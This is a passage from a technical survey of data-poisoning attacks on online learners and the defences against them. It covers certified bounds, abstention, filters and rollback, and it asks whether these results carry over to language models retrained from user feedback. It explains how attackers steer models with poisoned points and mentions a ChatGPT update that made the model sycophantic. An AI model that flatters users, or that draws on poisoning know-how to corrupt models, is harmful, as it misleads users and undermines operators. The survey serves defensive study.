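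The learner's next parameters depend only on its current parameters, θ, and the next point, so the past adds no further information and the parameters form a Markov process. The attacker therefore faces a Markov decision process, the kind of control problem that Zhang and colleagues studied. Here the state is θ alone, and the attacker's reward is the loss.

Solving that problem exactly is usually hopeless, because θ varies continuously in many dimensions. An upper bound is much easier. Pick any function λ of the parameters and compute

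C = max over θ and permitted z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ')] − λ(θ) }

where θ' is the model after the next update. No strategy can push the average loss above C. To see why, rearrange the definition into ℓ(θ) ≤ C + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ')] and add this up over T steps. Each λ term cancels against one from the next step, which leaves only the first and the last, and dividing by T makes those two negligible as long as λ doesn't grow too fast. Bose and colleagues reach the same result through the duality theory of linear programming.

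The centroid detector is a good test case. Let the loss be the displacement D and choose λ(D) = nD/(1−ν). Every term containing D then cancels, leaving ν/(1−ν), the ceiling from the limited-control model. A bad choice of λ still gives a valid bound, but one too loose to be useful, so the hard part is finding a good λ.

### The certificate for a running mean

For mean estimation, Bose and colleagues use the update

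θ' = (1 − η)θ + ηz + η × noise

where the learner adds the random noise itself, as a possible defence. The loss is the squared distance between θ and the true mean. They restrict λ to quadratic functions, which turns the search for the best one into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. (One term in their printed formula has the wrong sign. As printed, no λ satisfies the conditions.)

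On a line, you can do the calculation by hand. Put the true mean at 0 and let the attacker send anything between −1 and 1. Let v be the variance of the benign points and s the variance of the added noise. With λ(θ) = Aθ², the expected value after an update is

E[λ(θ')] = A[(1−η)²θ² + 2η(1−η)νθz + η²(νz² + (1−ν)v + s)]

The worst attack point is 1 or −1, whichever is on the same side as θ. Putting that in, maximising over θ and then choosing the A that gives the lowest bound leads to

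C = (a + √(a² + b))²

with a = ν(1−η)/(2−η) and b = η(ν + (1−ν)v + s)/(2−η).

The square root of C limits the root-mean-square distance between the learner's mean and the true one. For ν = 0.05, v = 0.1 and no added noise, it compares as follows with a simple attacker who sends the point 1 every time:

| Learning rate η | Distance with no attack | Distance under the simple attack | Certified limit |
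|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.100 | 0.114 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.062 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The certificate is fairly tight here. At η = 0.01, no adaptive attacker can gain more than 9 per cent over one who sends the same point at every step. If the learner starts at the true mean, the limit also holds for the average over any number of steps, because λ starts at zero and never goes negative.

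As η shrinks, the limit approaches ν, which was also the upper bound for a centroid detector with a fixed acceptance ball. The permitted set does not move in either case. Small learning rates appear to have no drawback in the table because the benign distribution never changes in this model.

### Does adding noise help?

Bose and colleagues tested noise as a defence in 20 dimensions. They tuned the noise on 10 random Gaussian distributions and tried it on 50 others. They report that noise with a tuned shape significantly outperformed no defence.

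This is hard to reconcile with their own certificate. The noise enters the formula only through s, and raising s can only raise C. In the example above with η = 0.01, noise as variable as the benign data raises the certified limit from 0.062 to 0.068. Noise also cannot reduce the harm done by the best attacker. An attacker who sees the data can ignore the noise and send the points he would have sent to a noiseless learner, and the noise then only adds its own variance to the squared error. Perhaps the attacker in the experiment was not the best one against a noisy learner.

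The tuning also seems to underestimate the error that noise adds when nobody attacks. In their appendix, Bose and colleagues put this error at η² times the noise variance, which counts only a single step. But noise from earlier steps remains in the mean, so the total is about η/2 times the variance, or 50 times as much at η = 0.01. These problems don't affect the general bound, which is sound, but they do make the case for noise in mean estimation weak.

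### Certificates for classifiers

The other worked case is a linear classifier trained by gradient steps on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − θ·z), where z is the input multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) and has length at most 1. A penalty of strength σ on large weights gives the update

θ' = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θ·z ≤ 1, and θ' = (1 − ση)θ otherwise

The penalty keeps the length of θ to at most 1/σ, whatever points arrive. If θ has exactly that length, the shrinkage removes η, and a new point can add back at most η. This alone limits the hinge loss to 1 + 1/σ even if the attacker controls every point, but that is a very weak guarantee. For the strongest penalty that Bose and colleagues tried, σ = 0.06, the limit is 17.7, while a model that outputs zero for everything has a loss of 1.

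Their certificate gives a better bound by using the fact that the attacker controls only a limited share of the points. The learner updates on a point only if a condition holds, which makes the optimization problem non-convex. For the attack point, they compute one bound for the case where it triggers an update and another for the case where it doesn't, and keep the larger. For the benign points, they allow the condition to be partly true, which makes the problem solvable but loosens the bound.

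The operator can use the certificate to choose η and σ before the stream starts. Bose and colleagues minimise

(loss without an attack) + κ × (certificate)

averaged over similar tasks for which data already exist, where κ sets the weight on security. To prepare for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, for instance, they used 4 against 9, 5 against 8, 3 against 8 and 0 against 6. They also ran tests on clothing pictures, CIFAR10, and helpfulness and correctness ratings of a language model's answers. The attacker's share went from 1 to 5 per cent.

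Bose and colleagues compared the certificates with three attacks. Two moved the attack point along the gradient of the attacker's loss, one in a single step and the other in several, and the third flipped labels. The measured losses stayed below the certificates in every case, and tuned settings had lower certificates than arbitrary ones. They report the values only as curves.

No attack should exceed a correct upper bound, so the first result mainly checks the calculation. The gap between the attacks and the certificate is more interesting, and could come from a loose bound or weak attacks. The attacks may well be weak, because all three pick each point without planning ahead, and Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who planned did far more damage than greedy ones.

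The certificate also covers only part of the system. The learner in these tests is a linear layer on top of a fixed, pretrained network, whose output Bose and colleagues reduce to 30 dimensions, and they assume that nobody has poisoned the network. They also treat a finite set of training points as the whole benign distribution, so the bound may fail if the live data differ from it. Finally, they assume that chance decides at each step whether an attack point arrives, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who saves up points for a burst.

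### Certificates for data poisoned once

Most earlier certificates concern a dataset that the attacker poisons before training begins. One family of methods splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. An attack point lands in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 100 models split 70 to 30, an attacker needs at least 20 points to produce a tie. The drawback is having to train 100 models.

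Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model instead. They follow the training procedure step by step and compute a region that contains every set of parameters the permitted changes to the training data could produce. If every model in the region classifies an input correctly, no permitted attack can change that answer. The region may include parameters that no permitted attack could produce, so the method can fail to certify a model that is safe.

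Adaptivity, which Bose and colleagues present as the main difference between their certificate and these, is a smaller difference than it sounds, because Sosnin and colleagues already assume a clairvoyant attacker who also knows every detail of training. On a single pass through a fixed stream, at least if training involves no random choices, an adaptive attacker can't do better than a clairvoyant one, who could plan the same points in advance.

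Two other differences matter more for an online learner. Sosnin and colleagues' method needs the data before it can run, and most of an online learner's data haven't arrived yet. The voting method tolerates a fixed number of attack points, which an attacker who controls 5 per cent of an endless stream will eventually exceed.

Wang and Feizi's *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2024) limits attacks in time, which seems to suit bursts better. Bose and colleagues call its setting the closest to their own, but note that its attacker still poisons offline datasets in one shot.

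### How correct labels can still cause endless mistakes

All of these certificates assume a limit on how much the attacker can send. Without such a limit, a learner can fail on very simple problems, even if every label is correct.

Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 up to some unknown threshold and 0 above it. The labels seen so far determine the answer everywhere except in the gap between the largest input labelled 1 and the smallest labelled 0. With random data, this gap shrinks quickly. The k-th point can fall in the gap only if it is the closest of the first k points to the threshold on its side, and the chance of that is at most 2/k. Over 10,000 points, fewer than 19 fall in the gap on average.

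An attacker who chooses the inputs can pick the threshold at random beforehand and always send the midpoint of the gap. Each label is then a fair coin toss, so any learner gets half of them wrong on average. The gap halves with each point but never closes. After ten points it is about a thousandth of its original width, but the learner is as likely to get the eleventh label wrong as the first.

Two measures of complexity capture the difference. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold gives 0 to the smaller of two numbers and 1 to the larger. A finite VC dimension is enough for learning from random data. Learning from hostile inputs requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an attacker can force on the best learner, and for thresholds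 on the real line it is infinite. (On a computer that stores inputs as 32-bit numbers, the attacker runs out of midpoints after about 32, so "endless" is a slight exaggeration in practice.)

### Letting the learner decline to answer

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, address this problem by letting the learner abstain. In their setting, benign inputs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the attacker may inject any number of other inputs. A fixed rule correctly labels every input, including the injected ones. For each input, the learner either predicts the label or abstains, and then sees the true label. It never finds out which inputs the attacker injected.

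Two counts measure how well it does over T rounds:

- Mistakes: wrong predictions, on benign and attack points alike.
- Benign abstentions: benign points on which the learner abstained.

The learner is not penalized for abstaining on an attack point. It can count its mistakes but not its abstentions on benign points, because it doesn't know which points those are.

For a threshold, the learner abstains inside the gap and answers everywhere else, so it never makes a mistake. Attack points have correct labels, so they can only narrow the gap. The k-th benign point therefore falls in the gap with probability at most 2/k. On average, the learner abstains on fewer than 19 of 10,000 benign points, no matter how many attack points arrive.

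Answering only when certain doesn't work for richer problems. Suppose the label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 elsewhere, and the interval is so short that benign points practically never fall in it. Any new number might lie inside, so a learner that answers only when certain would abstain on every new benign point forever. It has to risk some mistakes, but it should risk only those that would give it a lot of information. Here it should predict 0. If that is wrong, it has found a point inside the interval and only has to locate the two thresholds at its ends.

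### If the learner knows the benign distribution

Goel and colleagues turn this idea into a general algorithm for a learner that knows the benign distribution. As Yu and Blanchard (2026) describe it in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, the learner measures its remaining uncertainty by ρ_k, the probability that the rules still consistent with the data could label k fresh benign points in every possible combination. For each new input, the learner calculates what ρ_k would become under each label. If ρ_k would keep at least 60 per cent of its current value under both, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave ρ_k larger, so a mistake reduces ρ_k by at least 40 per cent.

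The learner starts with k = d and moves to smaller values of k as each ρ_k becomes negligible. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and d benign abstentions. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve on this by tracking all values of k at once in a weighted sum:

Θ = ρ_0 + βρ_1 + β²ρ_2 + … + β^d ρ_d

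The learner abstains if both labels would leave more than three quarters of Θ. Since Θ starts at no more than (1+β)^d, never falls below 1 and loses at least a quarter with every mistake,

mistakes ≤ d ln(1+β) / ln(4/3)

They also prove that a benign point triggers an abstention with probability at most 2/β, so the expected number of benign abstentions is at most 2T/β. With β = T, that expected number is at most two. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes, even against an adaptive attacker who supplies nearly all the points.

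This guarantee is strong, but it requires the learner to know the benign distribution extremely well. Goel and colleagues' algorithm uses probabilities that can be as small as T^(−d), or 10^(−60) in this example. Estimating them naively would take more samples than any real operator has, because the number needed grows like T to a power proportional to d, as Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*.

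### If the benign distribution is unknown

Edelman and Goel prove that this knowledge matters. Without it, some problems with a VC dimension of only 1 force every learner to make on the order of √T errors, counting both mistakes and benign abstentions.

For example, the construction can divide 10,000 rounds into 100 blocks of 100. Each block has its own set of 100 possible inputs, exactly one of which has the label 1, and each round draws an input at random from its block's set. The benign distribution is the one used in a single secret block, and the attacker injects the data in all the other blocks. The learner cannot tell from the data which block is benign.

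A learner that predicts 0 for every unfamiliar input makes a mistake the first time the special input appears in a block, which happens in about 63 of the 100 blocks. A learner that abstains on unfamiliar inputs until it has found the special one makes no mistakes, but it abstains about 44 times in the benign block. Mixing the two strategies still trades mistakes against abstentions. If the learner knew the benign distribution, it could abstain without penalty in the 99 hostile blocks and predict 0 in the benign one, making at most one mistake.

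Three papers from 2026 work out how close a learner can get to this limit. In the table, "fixed" means that the attacker must choose all his points before the stream starts. The rates for an unknown distribution leave out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Benign distribution | Attacker | Problem | Mistakes plus benign abstentions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Adaptive | Any with VC dimension d | d log T | Blanchard and colleagues |
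| Unknown | Adaptive | Straight-line boundaries in the plane | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Fixed | Any with VC dimension d | d² T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Fixed | Any with VC dimension d | √(dT) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| Unknown | Adaptive | Linear classifiers with p inputs | p⁵ √T | Blanchard and colleagues |

The second row is striking because, as Edelman and Goel point out, earlier work had shown that straight-line boundaries cannot be learned robustly when an attacker adds correctly labelled training data and the learner may not abstain. In that setting, the attacker adds many points to make the learner misclassify one chosen input, which counts as only one error here.

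Blanchard and colleagues reach √(dT) by replacing the probabilities in Θ with a count taken from the data. The learner looks for sets of past points whose labels would still be undecided if it forgot them, and adds up their weights. It uses a sum rather than the fraction of past sets that are undecided because an attacker could drive the fraction towards zero, without settling any undecided labels, by sending many copies of a point whose label the learner already knows. Those copies would not reduce the sum.

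The proof then uses the assumption that benign points are equally likely to arrive in any order. In any history, only a limited number of points would make the learner abstain if they came last, so the latest benign point is unlikely to be one of them. This argument fails against an adaptive attacker, because the attacker would have sent different points if the benign points had arrived in a different order. The known results for adaptive attackers require extra structure, which linear classifiers have. It is still open whether a learner can cope with adaptive attackers on every problem of finite VC dimension.

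### What abstention costs

For attackers who fix their points in advance, the upper and lower bounds now grow at the same rate, but their values are far apart. With d = 10 and a million rounds, Blanchard and colleagues' balanced setting allows up to about 21,500 mistakes, while their lower bound shows only that some problem forces every learner to make at least 3 errors. The guarantee for linear classifiers against adaptive attackers is weaker still, because it includes a term of p⁵ log⁵ T. For points in the plane (p = 2), that term exceeds the number of rounds until the stream reaches about 60 million points, even with every hidden constant set to 1.

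The bounds allow any number of attack points, but they depend on T, which includes those points. If fewer than √(dT) of the arrivals are benign (about 0.3 per cent in the example with d = 10), the learner could abstain on every benign point and still satisfy the bound.

Blanchard and colleagues say that computing the weighted sums in these algorithms would typically take time exponential in d, and they leave efficient versions as an open problem. For now, the results show what is possible in principle but don't provide a practical algorithm.

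The most serious limitation of these guarantees against poisoning is that they assume correct labels. The learners permanently discard any rule that disagrees with a label, so one false label can eliminate the true rule. In the threshold problem, a single 0 far below the threshold would make the learner confidently wrong about every point between that one and the threshold. The guarantees therefore don't cover label-flipping attacks, which do much harm to gradient learners, although Bose and colleagues' certificate covers them. In *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, Montasser (2026) studies abstention in the agnostic setting, where no rule has to fit every label.

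A milder assumption is that the learner receives a label even when it abstains. Blanchard and colleagues drop this assumption and prove nearly the same bounds. Their setting fits a moderation system that never learns whether a post it held back was harmless.

The scoring does not penalize a learner for abstaining on an attack point, but in practice these abstentions can create work for people. Yu and Blanchard suggest that an abstention could send a case to a human reviewer, as in medical diagnosis. An attacker who injects 100,000 strange inputs could then add 100,000 cases to the reviewers' queue and delay review of the benign ones.

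## Which defences follow from each analysis, and how do they perform?

A defender who might face an attacker with full control can keep unverified points out of training, or reduce each point's influence by using a longer window or a smaller learning rate. Reducing each point's influence slows the model's response to both attacks and legitimate change.

If benign points keep arriving, the defender has more options, because the ceiling ν/(1−ν) depends on the attacker's share of the points and not on how long the attack lasts. The defender can cap the share that any one source supplies, keep benign data flowing, and stop updating when the detector starts to reject benign points.

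A cap on each source's share of the training data fails if one attacker can pose as many sources. With a limit of 1 per cent per account, someone with 16 accounts could supply 16 per cent of the data, the share that got the WebDAV exploit accepted in Kloft and Laskov's simulation.

An operator can keep benign data in the training stream by replaying stored points. If the centroid detector trains on one verified old point for every new arrival, the attacker's share of the training data halves, so the share of traffic he needs for the WebDAV exploit doubles from about 15 to about 30 per cent. Even if he supplies every new point, he can't move the centre by more than one radius on average. But replay also halves the detector's response to legitimate change, so if the benign mean shifts permanently by 0.1 radii, the centre moves by only 0.05.

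| Defence | Result behind it | What it assumes | Cost in adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer window or smaller learning rate | A fixed-window attack takes nD points | The attacker can't keep sending forever | Slower response to all change |
| Training only on verified data | Rejected points cannot move the model | Someone can verify points correctly | Learning waits for the checks |
| A cap on each source's share | Ceiling of ν/(1−ν) | One attacker can't pose as many sources | Slower response to change that few sources report |
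| Replaying stored benign points | Benign points pull the centre back | The stored points are clean and still typical | The model follows change only partway |
| Pausing when false alarms rise | The ceiling with a false-positive limit | The operator knows which alarms are false | No learning during the pause |
| A fixed acceptance rule | Ceiling of ν for the centroid detector | Clean initial data and little drift | Rejects legitimate novelty |
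| Training on a cached batch | A large batch dilutes a burst | The cache also holds many benign points | A delay as long as the caching period |
| Rejecting points that harm accuracy | Experiments only | Fresh, trusted labels | Rejects change that the trusted data lack |
| Returning to a saved model | Error of order K²/T after K attacks in T batches | Attacks are rare and detectable | Discards good batches along with bad ones |

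### Four filters and a simple attack

Wang and colleagues analysed fixed acceptance rules for a logistic regression model that updates on every point. They compared four filters:

- The norm filter accepts any input x with ‖x‖ ≤ R.
- The labelling oracle lets the attacker choose the input, but a trusted person or program supplies the label.
- The centroid filter accepts a point within a distance τ of the centroid of its class.
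- The Slab filter also compares a point with its class centroid, but only along the line that joins the two class centroids.

The last two use centroids computed from clean initial data. All four limit the length of x to R.

The attacker knows the filter and may insert up to K points anywhere in the stream. He wants to turn the current model θ into a target model θ*. To test the filters, Wang and colleagues use a deliberately crude method called SimplisticAttack, in which every attack point lies in the direction from the current model to the target:

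x = γ(θ* − θ), with label +1

The attacker chooses γ so that x stays within the limit R and the model doesn't overshoot, then rescales x if the filter requires it. The attacker can also send −x with the label −1, which has the same effect on the model.

Putting this point into the logistic update shows that each step closes a fraction

ηγ / (1 + exp(γ θ·(θ* − θ)))

of the remaining gap. The gap therefore shrinks geometrically, and the attacker gets within a distance ε of the target after about C log(1/ε) points. For small R, the constant C is roughly 2‖θ* − θ‖/(ηR). Halving either the permitted length or the learning rate doubles the number of points he needs.

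For example, suppose that the weights have length 1, the target is their exact reverse, and R = 0.1. The attacker needs about 9,400 points to shrink the gap tenfold when η = 0.01, and about 93 when η = 1. The norm filter can slow this attack but never stop it, because the attack works with points short enough to pass. Reducing R also slows honest learning and eventually makes the filter reject benign data.

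### When no number of points is enough

Because (x, −1) and (−x, +1) have the same effect, we can describe any point by its push, u = yx. Each update adds a positive multiple of u to the model, so the final model is the initial one plus a sum of positive multiples of permitted pushes. If all the permitted pushes lie in a convex region that the ray from the origin through the target never enters, no sequence of them can produce the target.

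Wang and colleagues call this the hard regime. In the easy regime, the filter permits short pushes straight towards the target, and SimplisticAttack succeeds quickly. The shape and position of the permitted region determine whether an attack is possible, and the region's size and the learning rate determine how long it takes.

For the centroid filter, attacks are easy once τ exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, because the permitted ball then contains the origin. They are impossible if both centroids push the model away from the target and neither ball is wide enough to contain a point that pushes it toward the target.

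A rough calculation shows why the Slab filter can do better. Suppose the two centroids lie one unit on either side of the origin, and benign pictures with 784 pixels vary by 0.1 units in every direction. A typical picture is then 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 units from its centroid. A centroid filter wide enough to accept it also contains the origin, which makes attacks easy. But along the line between the centroids, the same picture is only about 0.1 units from its centroid, so the Slab filter can accept nearly all benign pictures and still exclude the origin.

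This protection applies only to attacks that try to reverse the model along that one line. An attacker who wants the model to rely on an irrelevant feature can still send points with large values of that feature, up to the norm limit.

The labelling oracle has a similar weakness. If the correct labels follow a linear rule with weights w, every correctly labelled push u satisfies w·u ≥ 0. The attacker therefore cannot reverse the model, but he can turn it almost 90 degrees away from w by choosing inputs near the rule's boundary. Wang and colleagues did not test this filter because they had no suitable labelling functions.

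Between the two regimes, a filter may permit large inputs that push the model towards the target but no small ones. Suppose a model with a single weight has to move from 0.5 to 1, with η = 1. An attacker who can choose any input needs one point, x = 1.629. If the filter permits only x = 10, the attacker needs at least 8 points, and if it permits only x = 20, at least 551, because the model already classifies these large inputs confidently and they barely change it. If the filter permits only x = 2.5, the first step overshoots to about 1.06 and no later point can bring the weight back to 1.

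### How the filters performed

Wang and colleagues' first experiments used four classification tasks: breast cancer records with 9 features, film reviews with 100 features, and two sets of 784-pixel images (handwritten 1s and 7s, and bags and sandals). The attacker added 80 points to the cancer data, 200 to the reviews and 100 to each image set, always at the end of the stream. The target was the exact reverse of the model learned from clean data.

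The norm filter was the weakest, as predicted. The Slab filter was potentially the strongest, and its hard-to-attack regime included settings that kept 70 to 80 per cent of the clean points. The predicted boundaries were only approximately right. With tight filters that the theory classed as easy to attack, the attacker often ran out of points before reaching the target. The same attacks succeeded when Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.01 or 0.05 to 1, which shows that the small learning rate, rather than the filter, had been protecting the model.

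These tests evaluated only the final model. In a second set of tests, the attack points arrived at random positions, and Wang and colleagues counted mistakes on benign points throughout the stream. An attacker then competes with the benign data, and his success depends on how fast the model learns from it.

They prove this with two extreme cases. In both, the learner uses a norm filter and the attacker may add one point for every ten clean ones. In the first, the inputs are +1 and −1, labelled by their sign, and the attacker can cause mistakes on at most 10 per cent of the clean points. In the second, there are 10,000 features, and each clean point contains only one, while an attack point can contain 1,000. Such an attack point lowers the weights by about 16 in total, while a clean point raises them by about 0.5. With probability above 99 per cent, the attacker then causes mistakes on at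 least half of the first million clean points.

The real tasks fell between these extremes. With 10 per cent of the stream poisoned, the error was lowest on the cancer data and highest on the film reviews. On the reviews, attacks on weakly defended models could cause more mistakes than there were attack points. The Slab filter did best on all four tasks and kept the error low even when 20 per cent of the stream was poisoned. The best settings mostly kept 70 or 90 per cent of the clean points. Stricter filters discarded too much useful data.

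This is good evidence for the Slab filter on linear classifiers, if the centroids are clean and stay accurate. If the stream drifts, the operator would have to re-estimate them, and doing so from unverified arrivals would let the attacker move the filter. Filters are also not dependable for regression models, where Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that attackers can evade existing defences by doing less damage to stay inconspicuous.

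### Waiting before training

*Curie* (2016), which proposes a defence for support vector machines, a type of classifier, distinguishes two ways of keeping up with changing data. A model can update on every point, or store the points in a buffer and retrain after a fixed time or when its performance drops. Waiting does not by itself make the data safer, because an attacker can poison the buffer too.

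Retraining on large batches makes bursts less effective. Suppose the detector on Kloft and Laskov's server computed its centre once a day, as the mean of all the day's requests. A burst of 180 attack points would make up 1.2 per cent of that batch and move the centre by about 0.012 radii, compared with 0.18 for a window of 1,000 that updates on every point. To have the same effect on the daily mean, the attacker would have to supply a high share of the requests all day.

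An attacker who knows the schedule can still exploit it. If a drop in performance triggers retraining, the attacker could fill the buffer with attack points and then send inputs that the model gets wrong, so that retraining starts before benign points dilute the malicious ones. A fixed schedule avoids this but leaves the model out of date for longer after a sudden legitimate change.

### Rejecting points that harm accuracy

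An operator can check what training on a point does instead of checking where the point lies. Nelson describes such a defence, Reject On Negative Impact, for the spam filter SpamBayes. For each new message, the operator trains one filter with it and one without it, then compares their accuracy on messages with trusted labels. The operator repeats this with several random training sets and leaves the message out if it lowers accuracy much more than ordinary messages do.

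The defence addresses threats such as the dictionary attack, which made SpamBayes unusable with 101 messages added to a training set of 10,000. Nelson reports that the defence stops some attacks. An alternative defence adjusted the thresholds SpamBayes uses to separate spam from legitimate mail. It sent fewer legitimate messages to the spam folder but let more spam through.

A targeted attack is probably harder to catch this way. Nelson gives the example of a company that sends spam containing words from a competitor's expected bid, so that the filter hides the bid when it arrives. If the trusted messages contain nothing like the bid, the filter's accuracy on them will barely change. Slow attacks are probably harder to catch too, because one attack point moves a centroid with a window of 1,000 by only 0.001 radii, which will rarely change how any trusted example is classified.

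The accumulative attack from Pang and colleagues uses preparatory points designed to leave accuracy almost unchanged. In a simulation of federated learning, they tested gradient clipping, which caps the length of each update. With a cap of 1, attacks without preparatory points had almost no effect, but the strongest attack with them still reduced accuracy to 61.87 per cent. A cap of 0.1 kept accuracy at 76.55 per cent or above. Clipping also slowed normal training.

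If the benign data change but the trusted examples do not, a useful new point may look harmful, so the operator has to keep labelling fresh examples. The operator also has to train several extra models for every candidate point.

### Returning to a saved model

An operator who notices that a harmful batch got through can restore an earlier model. Pawlak and colleagues save the model before each new group of classes, train on the group, and then measure how much the network's internal activations have changed. If the change exceeds a threshold, they restore the saved model and skip the group. They set the threshold using one early group that they assume is clean.

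In a test where 8 per cent of the groups were poisoned, this check caught 80 per cent of the attacks that distorted every class in a group and 60 per cent of those that distorted half the classes. Its overall accuracy was 92.3 per cent for the first type of attack and 86.2 per cent for the second, while a check that never raised an alarm would have scored 92 per cent. This works out to about 6 correct and 6 false alarms per 100 groups for the first type, and about 5 correct and 11 false for the second. The check may still be worthwhile if missing an attack does much more harm than skipping a group.

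An attacker who knows about the check can use milder distortions, which are harder to detect but do less harm. The mildest had a negligible effect on the other groups.

### A theory of attacks on batches

Hu and Duan analyse when such defences can work for models that train on one batch after another, with a penalty for large changes. The attacker poisons K of the T batches, and M limits the average squared size of the change to each poisoned batch. Attacks are rare if K stays fixed as T grows, and frequent if K grows in proportion to T. Their size is bounded if M grows more slowly than T.

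| Attacks | Size of each | Shifts the average? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Rare | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges with rollback |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges with a suitable penalty |

The proof for the first row uses a model with a single weight. Its error after batch t is

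e_t = c_t e_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(noise + attack)

where c_t is between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. Suppose that the attacker adds the same shift Δ to every batch. If the learner eventually forgets its initial error, its expected error ends up at Δ. If it doesn't forget, the initial error remains.

In this proof the attacker poisons every batch, so no learner could recover. If the attacker shifts only a share ν of the batches, a learner that weights them all equally ends up νΔ from the truth. It still fails to converge, but the error may be tolerable when ν is small. A learner that takes the median of the batches, which the theorem does not cover, could limit the error however large Δ is, as long as ν is below one half.

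For rare attacks, Hu and Duan use a rollback rule. A large update could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch correcting earlier poison, so they combine the last two updates into a score that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is too high, the learner discards both batches and restores the model it had before them.

In linear regression with poisoned labels, this leaves an error of order K²/(εT), where ε is the permitted chance of a false alarm. An attack that stays just below the threshold can shift one batch by an amount proportional to √(T/ε), and that batch has weight about 1/T in the final model. Adding up K such shifts and squaring the total gives K²/(εT).

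The rule caught all ten attacks in streams of 100 batches, both with a linear layer on a pretrained network and with a small network trained from scratch. This is encouraging, but the theorem provides little assurance for a test of this size, since K²/T is already 1. The attack on the pretrained network was also crude, adding 10 to each of the 768 features. Hu and Duan did not test an attacker who tries to keep the score low. In practice their rule flags a score more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five, so an attacker might raise that average gradually.

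Because the rollback discards two batches after each alarm, the attacker could also stop the model from learning at all by poisoning every second batch conspicuously enough to trigger an alarm.

Hu and Duan instead defend against frequent noise by adjusting the penalty. The attacker does the most harm by concentrating noise in the direction where the model is most sensitive. The defender assumes that every batch may be poisoned and strengthens the penalty in the vulnerable directions. The error still shrinks at a rate of 1/T, but in a special case their theorem gives a better constant than the standard penalty.

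Most of the benefit of Hu and Duan's method seems to come early, judging from a model with a single weight. In this model, the ordinary noise has variance 1, the attacker's noise has variance 10, and the initial squared error is 1. After 10 batches, their method reduces the squared error to 0.52, compared with 0.92 for the standard penalty. After 100 batches, the values are 0.099 and 0.108. Hu and Duan's own test on artificial data ran for only 10 batches, a point at which the advantage in the single-weight model is still large.

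On pictures, their method also reduced the loss of accuracy under frequent noise. They compared it with iCaRL, a replay method that stores a few old pictures per class and mixes them into later training. Against rare shifts, iCaRL did better than a standard penalty without rollback, because the clean stored pictures kept the model from drifting all the way. Against frequent noise, it did much worse than the methods with a penalty. An operator who chooses replay because it works against rare shifts may therefore be more exposed to frequent noise.

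## Do the results hold for large models that learn from their users?

Most of the results so far concern centroid detectors, linear models and fairly small classifiers. Some companies now retrain language models on what their users do, often several times a day. Not all of the theory applies to these models.

### How often do deployed models learn from users?

The best-documented examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains Tab on these choices. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one gets a reward of −0.25, so the model does best if it makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. Releasing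 a new version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues say that most other providers release a new model only every few months.

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, on a slower cycle, releasing a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Cursor described this system in March 2026, according to a course by Daily Dose of Data Science.

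Chatbots also learn from their users, though apparently less often. In its ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal. No attacker was involved, but the company's early assessment was that this change, combined with others, may have made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, highlighted OpenAI's admission that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

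Operators of spam filters, intrusion detectors and commercial recommenders publish much less about their retraining schedules. A recommender can also respond to each click without retraining its model, by updating its record of what that user likes. *The Like Trap* (2026) tests an attack on recommenders that show posts similar to those a user has liked, using AI agents as the users. The attacker supplied 200 posts in five stages. Agents liked many posts from the first two stages during the first 100 rounds, while posts from the last stage appeared mainly after that. Presumably, the posts agents liked in each stage were similar enough to those in the next for the recommender to show them. This looks much like the attack on the centroid detector, where each accepted point lets the next one lie further out.

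### What changes when a model retrains on large batches

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so at least 25 million arrive in a cycle of an hour and a half. Tab is therefore retrained in frequent batches, which is very different from updating on every point.

The ceiling of ν/(1−ν) should also hold for models that update on batches, because it depends only on averages and a batch update follows the average of its points. Short bursts of poisoned data lose most of their effect. If Cursor gave every request equal weight, an attacker who wanted a 1 per cent share of one Tab cycle would have to send about 46 requests a second for the whole cycle. Single-point learners are still more exposed than batch learners unless the attacker has to make the same change to a whole batch, which he usually doesn't.

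Composer changes at most about five times a day, so an attacker has fewer chances to react to the model. The certificate from Bose and colleagues covers any update rule in principle, but they computed it only for mean estimation and linear classifiers.

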